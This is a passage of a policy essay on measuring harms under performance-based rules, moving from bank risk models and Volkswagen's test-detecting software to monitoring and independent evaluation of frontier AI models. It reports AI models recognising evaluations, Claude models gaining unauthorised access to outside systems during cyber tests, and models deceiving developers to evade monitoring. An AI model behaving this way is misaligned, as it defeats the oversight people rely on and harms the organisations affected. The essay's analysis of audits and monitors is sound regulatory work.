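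The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that staff ran the new model through a chain of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was and reduced the reported risk. The bank's reviewers had approved the model after limited backtesting. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's reported average risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

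SR 11-7, including its advice to test old and new models against the same outcomes, had been in force for nine months. JPMorgan had a validation unit and a limit, but the limit failed because the office could change how it measured risk. A Senate subcommittee found that the OCC's examiners had received routine reports disclosing the breaches and the new model, but had not followed them up. An open rule needs someone to ask why a figure has suddenly halved, and to require the firm to report both versions until the change is explained.

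### Floors under the models

Supervisors worried about inconsistency as well as bias. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to rate the same borrowers. The ratings differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, although most banks were much closer to it.

The Committee responded in 2017 with an "output floor". A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, each scaled by its risk) twice, once with its own models and once with the Committee's standard formulas. The total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard total. If its models give €60 billion and the standard formulas give €100 billion, it has to hold capital against €72.5 billion. The EU is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

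The floor limits how much a bank can gain by under-reporting risk, without anyone having to prove that it under-reported. But a bank whose loans are safe has to hold capital as if they were riskier, which gives it a reason to make riskier loans. The Committee also set a minimum of 0.05% for the estimated chance that a company defaults. It stopped letting banks use the most flexible kind of model for loans to large companies and other banks. These borrowers default so rarely that a bank has few cases to estimate from and a supervisor has few to check.

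The Committee did not abolish internal models, and some evidence supports them. Cucinelli and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Risk in European Banks*, followed 177 western European banks from 2008 to 2015. Credit risk rose less in the downturn at banks that used their own models than at banks on the standard approach. They infer that building the models had improved risk management, which may be right, but banks that win approval for their own models also tend to be large and well equipped to begin with. The more basic argument for models is that the rules before Basel II required the same capital for a loan to almost any company, regardless of risk, and so rewarded banks for lending to riskier ones.

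### What carries over to AI

The incentive carries over most directly. An ambulance service that reports its own missed errors, and has to restrict its system above 40 per 10,000 calls, has a reason to find fewer of them. The German interest rates suggest that a regulator could usefully compare the figure a firm reports with the one it uses for its own decisions. If the service reported 30 missed errors per 10,000 calls but planned its staffing around 60, the regulator should ask why.

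The exercise with shared borrowers would also work for ambulance services. A regulator could give ten services the same recorded calls and compare their clinicians' verdicts. It would have reason to visit a service whose reviewers found half as many errors as the other services' reviewers did.

A floor is harder to copy. The Basel formulas assign risk weights from a table, without waiting to see who defaults, and nobody has a comparable table for misranked calls. The nearest equivalent is an audit by the regulator. Suppose the service's own method gave 20 missed errors per 10,000 calls and the regulator's audit gave 40. A floor set at 72.5% of the audit figure would make the service count 29. But even a quarterly audit of 5,700 unflagged calls could be off by about 15 per 10,000 either way, so chance alone could put the floor anywhere from 18 to 40. The regulator would do better to treat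 a large gap between the two figures as a reason to investigate.

The greatest difference is in what the firm finds out by itself. If a bank has 10,000 loans and 200 default, the missing payments appear in its accounts whatever its model predicted. No account book records the errors that the ambulance service's monitor misses. Researchers caught the banks because the defaults and trading losses happened in plain view. (Banks have a blind spot of their own, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.)

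A bank also bears much of the loss when its model fails, so it has some interest in following even a voluntary guideline. When an ambulance service's model misranks a caller, the loss falls on the caller instead of the service. A threshold based on material harm to the firm's own finances, like the one the OCC and FDIC adopted in August, would therefore be nearly useless in an ambulance rule.

The largest American banks have examiners who work on site all year, and those examiners still let JPMorgan's new model pass. An ambulance regulator might visit only once a year, so its rule would need to require the service to report any change of method in advance.

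## Testing the rule against manipulation and rare harms

The banks that under-reported their risk produced bad estimates. An accurate figure can also mislead the regulator, if the firm's system behaves well only while it is being measured. For the worst harms, a firm may have no figure to report, since years can pass before the first one happens.

### When the figure improves and safety does not

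American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a car could emit and left the technology to the manufacturer. Laboratories measured emissions while the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise this test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The software ran the emission controls in full only during the test, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road.

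The laboratories' instruments were accurate, so better calibration would not have helped. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with on-board equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

The EPA had already sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines over similar conduct in 1998, Coglianese and Nash recall in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The official test averaged each engine's results across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly made them more responsive by adjusting the fuel mix in a way that raised emissions. The manufacturers agreed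 to pay $83 million, then the EPA's largest settlement, and Volkswagen later faced a judgment of $14.7 billion.

A test can also mislead even when nobody cheats. The Regulatory Review mentions early American air bags, which manufacturers designed to pass a crash test that used a dummy the size of an average man. An air bag forceful enough to protect a man that size could kill a child or a small adult. The ambulance service would have the same problem if its reference set contained only clear calls from fluent speakers.

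In the early 1990s, New Zealand adopted performance-based building standards. They were too vague to enforce, and under them builders also turned to cheaper walls that trapped water and rotted the timber behind them. The damage could take years to show, but officials had to approve a house when it was new. Up to nearly 90,000 buildings leaked, and *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of $11.3 billion for the resulting liability.

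New Zealand replaced its failed regime in 2004 with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as more conservative but still performance-based. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese asks governments to study the pitfalls of performance standards alongside those of the alternatives. That seems right, because Volkswagen could have evaded a prescriptive rule too. If the law had required a particular catalytic converter, the company could have fitted it and programmed the car to switch it off.

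AI models can also behave differently when tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### Making the figure harder to fake

Volkswagen's software worked because it could detect when a car was being tested. The emergency-call audit is harder to game this way because it uses real calls, but only if the service doesn't know in advance which calls will be audited. Suppose the service knew that the audit always covered the first week of a quarter. It could bring in extra dispatchers to check every ranking that week and cut missed errors to 10 per 10,000 calls, then let them rise to 60 for the other twelve weeks. The audit would show a rate of 10, but the rate for the whole quarter would be about 56.

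The regulator or an outside auditor should therefore draw the sample, after the calls have ended. The order of the steps matters:

1. The service deposits the fingerprint of its log with an outsider, as the logging duty allows.
2. The auditor picks a random number, and a published program turns it into a list of calls.
3. The service hands over the records of those calls.

The service can't remove an awkward call undetected, because it deposited the fingerprint before it knew the list. It also can't accuse the auditor of picking difficult calls, because anyone can rerun the program.

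This protects the choice of calls from manipulation, but not the verdicts on them. Suppose the clinicians found 24 errors among 5,700 unflagged calls, and the service recorded 12 of them as correct rankings. An auditor who rechecked 300 of the calls marked correct would have only about a 50% chance of finding at least one of the 12. The auditor would have to recheck about 1,250 to raise that chance to 95%.

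Planting known errors takes much less work. The auditor could slip ten misranked calls from other ambulance services into the clinicians' pile. If the service hid half of all errors at random, the chance that all ten would come back correctly marked would be about 1 in 1,000. Honest clinicians overlook some errors too, so the auditor needs to know how many they normally miss before accusing anyone.

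A second measure helps when different people collect it. The service's own clinicians count missed errors, but hospitals record which patients arrive in a critical condition after a low-urgency ranking, and the telephone exchange records how many callers ring again because nobody has come. If reported missed errors fell by half while the hospital and exchange figures stayed the same, the regulator should investigate. It should not treat the discrepancy as proof of a breach, because those figures change for many reasons.

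Penalties have to make a false report more expensive than an honest report of bad results. Suppose that restricting the ranking system would cost the service €400,000 in extra dispatchers, and that the service has a one in five chance of getting caught if it hides the errors. In theory, any fine below €2 million would then leave it better off lying. The regulator can raise the fine or the chance of detection, and planting errors is a cheap way to raise the chance of detection. The regulator should also be lenient when an operator reports a breach promptly and accurately, because an operator that expects the same punishment either way has little reason to report one.

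### Harms too rare to count

None of these remedies helps if there are no failures to count. Suppose the worst failure is the ranking system losing a whole batch of calls during a disaster, and this has never happened. The service would like to use its clean record as evidence of safety.

If each call has a probability p of setting off such a failure, and calls are independent, the chance of seeing none in n calls is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

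(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n cases with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Calls without a failure | How long it takes | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,700 | One quarterly audit | 1 in 1,900 |
| 20,000 | One month | 1 in 6,700 |
| 240,000 | One year | 1 in 80,000 |
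| 3,000,000 | Twelve and a half years | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A year without such a failure therefore rules out only rates above 1 in 80,000. At that rate, the service would average three such failures a year, and about one year in twenty would still pass without any. If the developer replaces the system every month, the service may have only 20,000 relevant calls for each version.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one that was initially missed. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a setup mistake had left connected to the internet. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet,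 but the scan missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, compared with 1 in 47,000 for the three incidents in the original 141,000. The larger search deliberately covered a huge range of material, and many of its transcripts probably came from settings where no such break-in was possible. A rule that limits the rate of a rare event therefore has to define the denominator as the cases in which the event could have happened.

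The search found all four known incidents, but it could still have missed others. With no misses in four tries, the exact version of the calculation above gives an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate. Even that bound is too favorable to the search, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider search. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would be better evidence, but it would need to be enormous to find something this rare.

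For the most capable general-purpose models, even enormous samples may not be enough. A chatbot that handled a billion conversations in a day without a disaster could still, by the rule of three, cause an average of three a day. The independence assumption also fails, because someone trying to get help with a weapon will rephrase the request until one version works. A billion ordinary conversations are therefore poor evidence about that person's chances of success.

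### Near misses and warning signs

A drafter can instead count events that come before the harm and happen more often. For the ambulance service, a near miss might be a cardiac arrest that the system placed in one of the two least urgent categories, but that a dispatcher or crew caught in time. Suppose there are 60 of these a year and no deaths. The rate of deaths is

near misses per year × share of them that end in death

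and the service knows only the first of these. With no deaths in 60 cases, the rule of three puts the upper bound for the share at 5%. Sixty times 5% is three deaths a year, exactly the bound that the service already had from its 240,000 calls. So counting near misses adds nothing to its knowledge of the death rate unless the share comes from somewhere else, such as medical research on delays or the pooled records of many services.

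Near misses are more useful than deaths for detecting change, because the service could never detect a doubling of deaths within a quarter. It expects 60 near misses a year, or 15 a quarter. If it investigates whenever a quarter has 23 or more, it will investigate by chance about 3% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, and it will catch a doubling about 92% of the time.

This still depends on a real link between the near miss and the harm. After a 2005 explosion killed 15 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, an independent panel found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Slips and falls are easy to count, but they have different causes from explosions. Similarly, an ambulance service could reduce the number of sprained ankles ranked one level too low without making a lost batch of calls any less likely.

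A rule that limits a warning sign rather than the harm itself should therefore require evidence that the two are linked. The best evidence would be that services with more near misses also have more deaths, and that measures which reduce one reduce the other. Nobody can have this evidence for an event that has never happened, so the drafter has to rely on an argument about the mechanism, for example that the system can't lose a batch of calls unless its queue first exceeds a certain length. That argument may be good, but the rule should require the firm to write it down and someone independent to look for flaws in it.

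The count of near misses also depends on people reporting them. If dispatchers expect blame for every near miss, they will report fewer and the service will look safer. A limit on near misses would make this worse, so the count probably works better as a trigger for investigation than as a limit with a fine attached.

### What rules for the most capable models require

Laws aimed at catastrophes from general-purpose models mostly do not rely on measured rates. The AI Act requires providers of the models with the most serious risks to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter the Commission published in July 2025. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's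 law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the text fixes | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: accepting risk | Define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable | The levels must be measurable, but the provider sets them | Management-based |
| Code: monitoring after release | Gather information on whether risks remain acceptable | Examples of methods, but no metric or sample | Management-based |
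| Code: responsibility | Assign people and resources to managing risk | Four responsibilities | Management-based |
| Code: serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | Deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days | Prescriptive |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: framework | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk | Topics, but no limits | Management-based |
| SB 53: critical incidents | Report to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Prescriptive |
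| RAISE Act: critical incidents | Report to the state | 72 hours | Prescriptive |

None of these is a statistical monitoring obligation. The Code's monitoring measure suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and privacy-preserving log analysis. It also has providers give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed. A provider could do all of this without estimating how many dangerous requests its monitor misses.

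The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those for high-risk systems, but it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Providers must send updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. They keep the records for at least five years.

The duty on responsibility covers oversight, ownership of risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the duty and supplies a detailed checklist. An inspector could use the checklist to check whether someone at the company is in charge of monitoring, but not whether the monitoring works.

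SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must choose thresholds for dangerous capabilities, review their frameworks every year and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must also disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

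Most of the incidents that SB 53 lists involve deaths or injuries, but one is a warning sign. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is a sensible use of near misses, because the state can learn of a danger before anyone dies. But the developer reports only what it discovers, so a weak monitor again leads to fewer reports.

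SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the main duties begin. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By the same calculation as in the ambulance example, these penalties alone are unlikely to deter a large developer, though the publicity might.

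Management-based duties are a reasonable choice where nobody can measure the harm. A drafter could still add a statistical duty for the monitor, because an evaluator can create as many test cases as it needs:

> Each quarter, an independent evaluator shall send at least 300 unannounced, simulated attempts at prohibited use through ordinary customer accounts. The 95% upper bound on the share of these attempts that the provider's monitor misses shall not exceed 2%.

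With 300 attempts, the monitor could miss only one and still pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would fail about four times in five, so a provider would need a miss rate well below the limit or would have to pay for more attempts. The result would show how well the monitor catches attempts like the evaluator's. Real attackers may be more inventive, so the evaluator should keep changing its methods, and nobody should present the 2% as a bound on the chance of catastrophe.

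### How METR judged Anthropic's monitoring

If a rule sets no figure to check, experts have to judge how good the monitoring is. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. An appendix covers how Anthropic monitors internal use. Automated monitors check activity afterwards, and other controls block some actions before they happen.

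Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

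That last finding is the most important for a drafter. Someone who read only the public report would have overrated the monitoring, and outsiders who had seen more corrected that impression. The review was fairly light, though. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's description of its monitors and ran no tests of their own.

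In the spring, METR (2026) had found a similar gap between evidence and conclusion in Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider with the raw responses can catch that kind of miscount in minutes, which is a good argument for the recomputation test in the logging duty.

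A third case, from November, concerned a figure close to 2. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

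METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. With an uncertain estimate of 1.97, the true value could be above or below 2. The emergency-call clause handles such cases by fixing the test's false alarm rate and power in advance, so that the operator can't decide afterwards which side of the threshold it is on.

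### What evaluators may see and publish

These reviews took place under different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it wants public accountability but can't publish everything relevant because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the conditions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

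| | METR's October review | METR at Anthropic since 15 October | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Anthropic could remove anything, but removed nothing | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information |

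A veto does harm even if the company never uses it, because readers of a published review can't tell whether other reviews went unpublished, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its wording. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the veto and reported that they changed none of their conclusions, which is about as much as an evaluator can do under such terms.

Redactions were the bigger problem under the new arrangement. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on the missing material. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second reader useful.

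In late November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said the company could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

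Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But a bank can't end its examiners' access, and the examiners report to an authority with legal powers. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This removes one source of pressure, but evaluators such as METR still need Anthropic to grant them access.

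Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. A rule should therefore specify that evaluators test the whole system.

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. A law could make the evaluators' access compulsory and require that the regulator receive the unredacted report, under secrecy duties like those in Article 78 of the AI Act. The public would still read a redacted version, but the regulator, rather than the company, should decide what falls within each redaction category.
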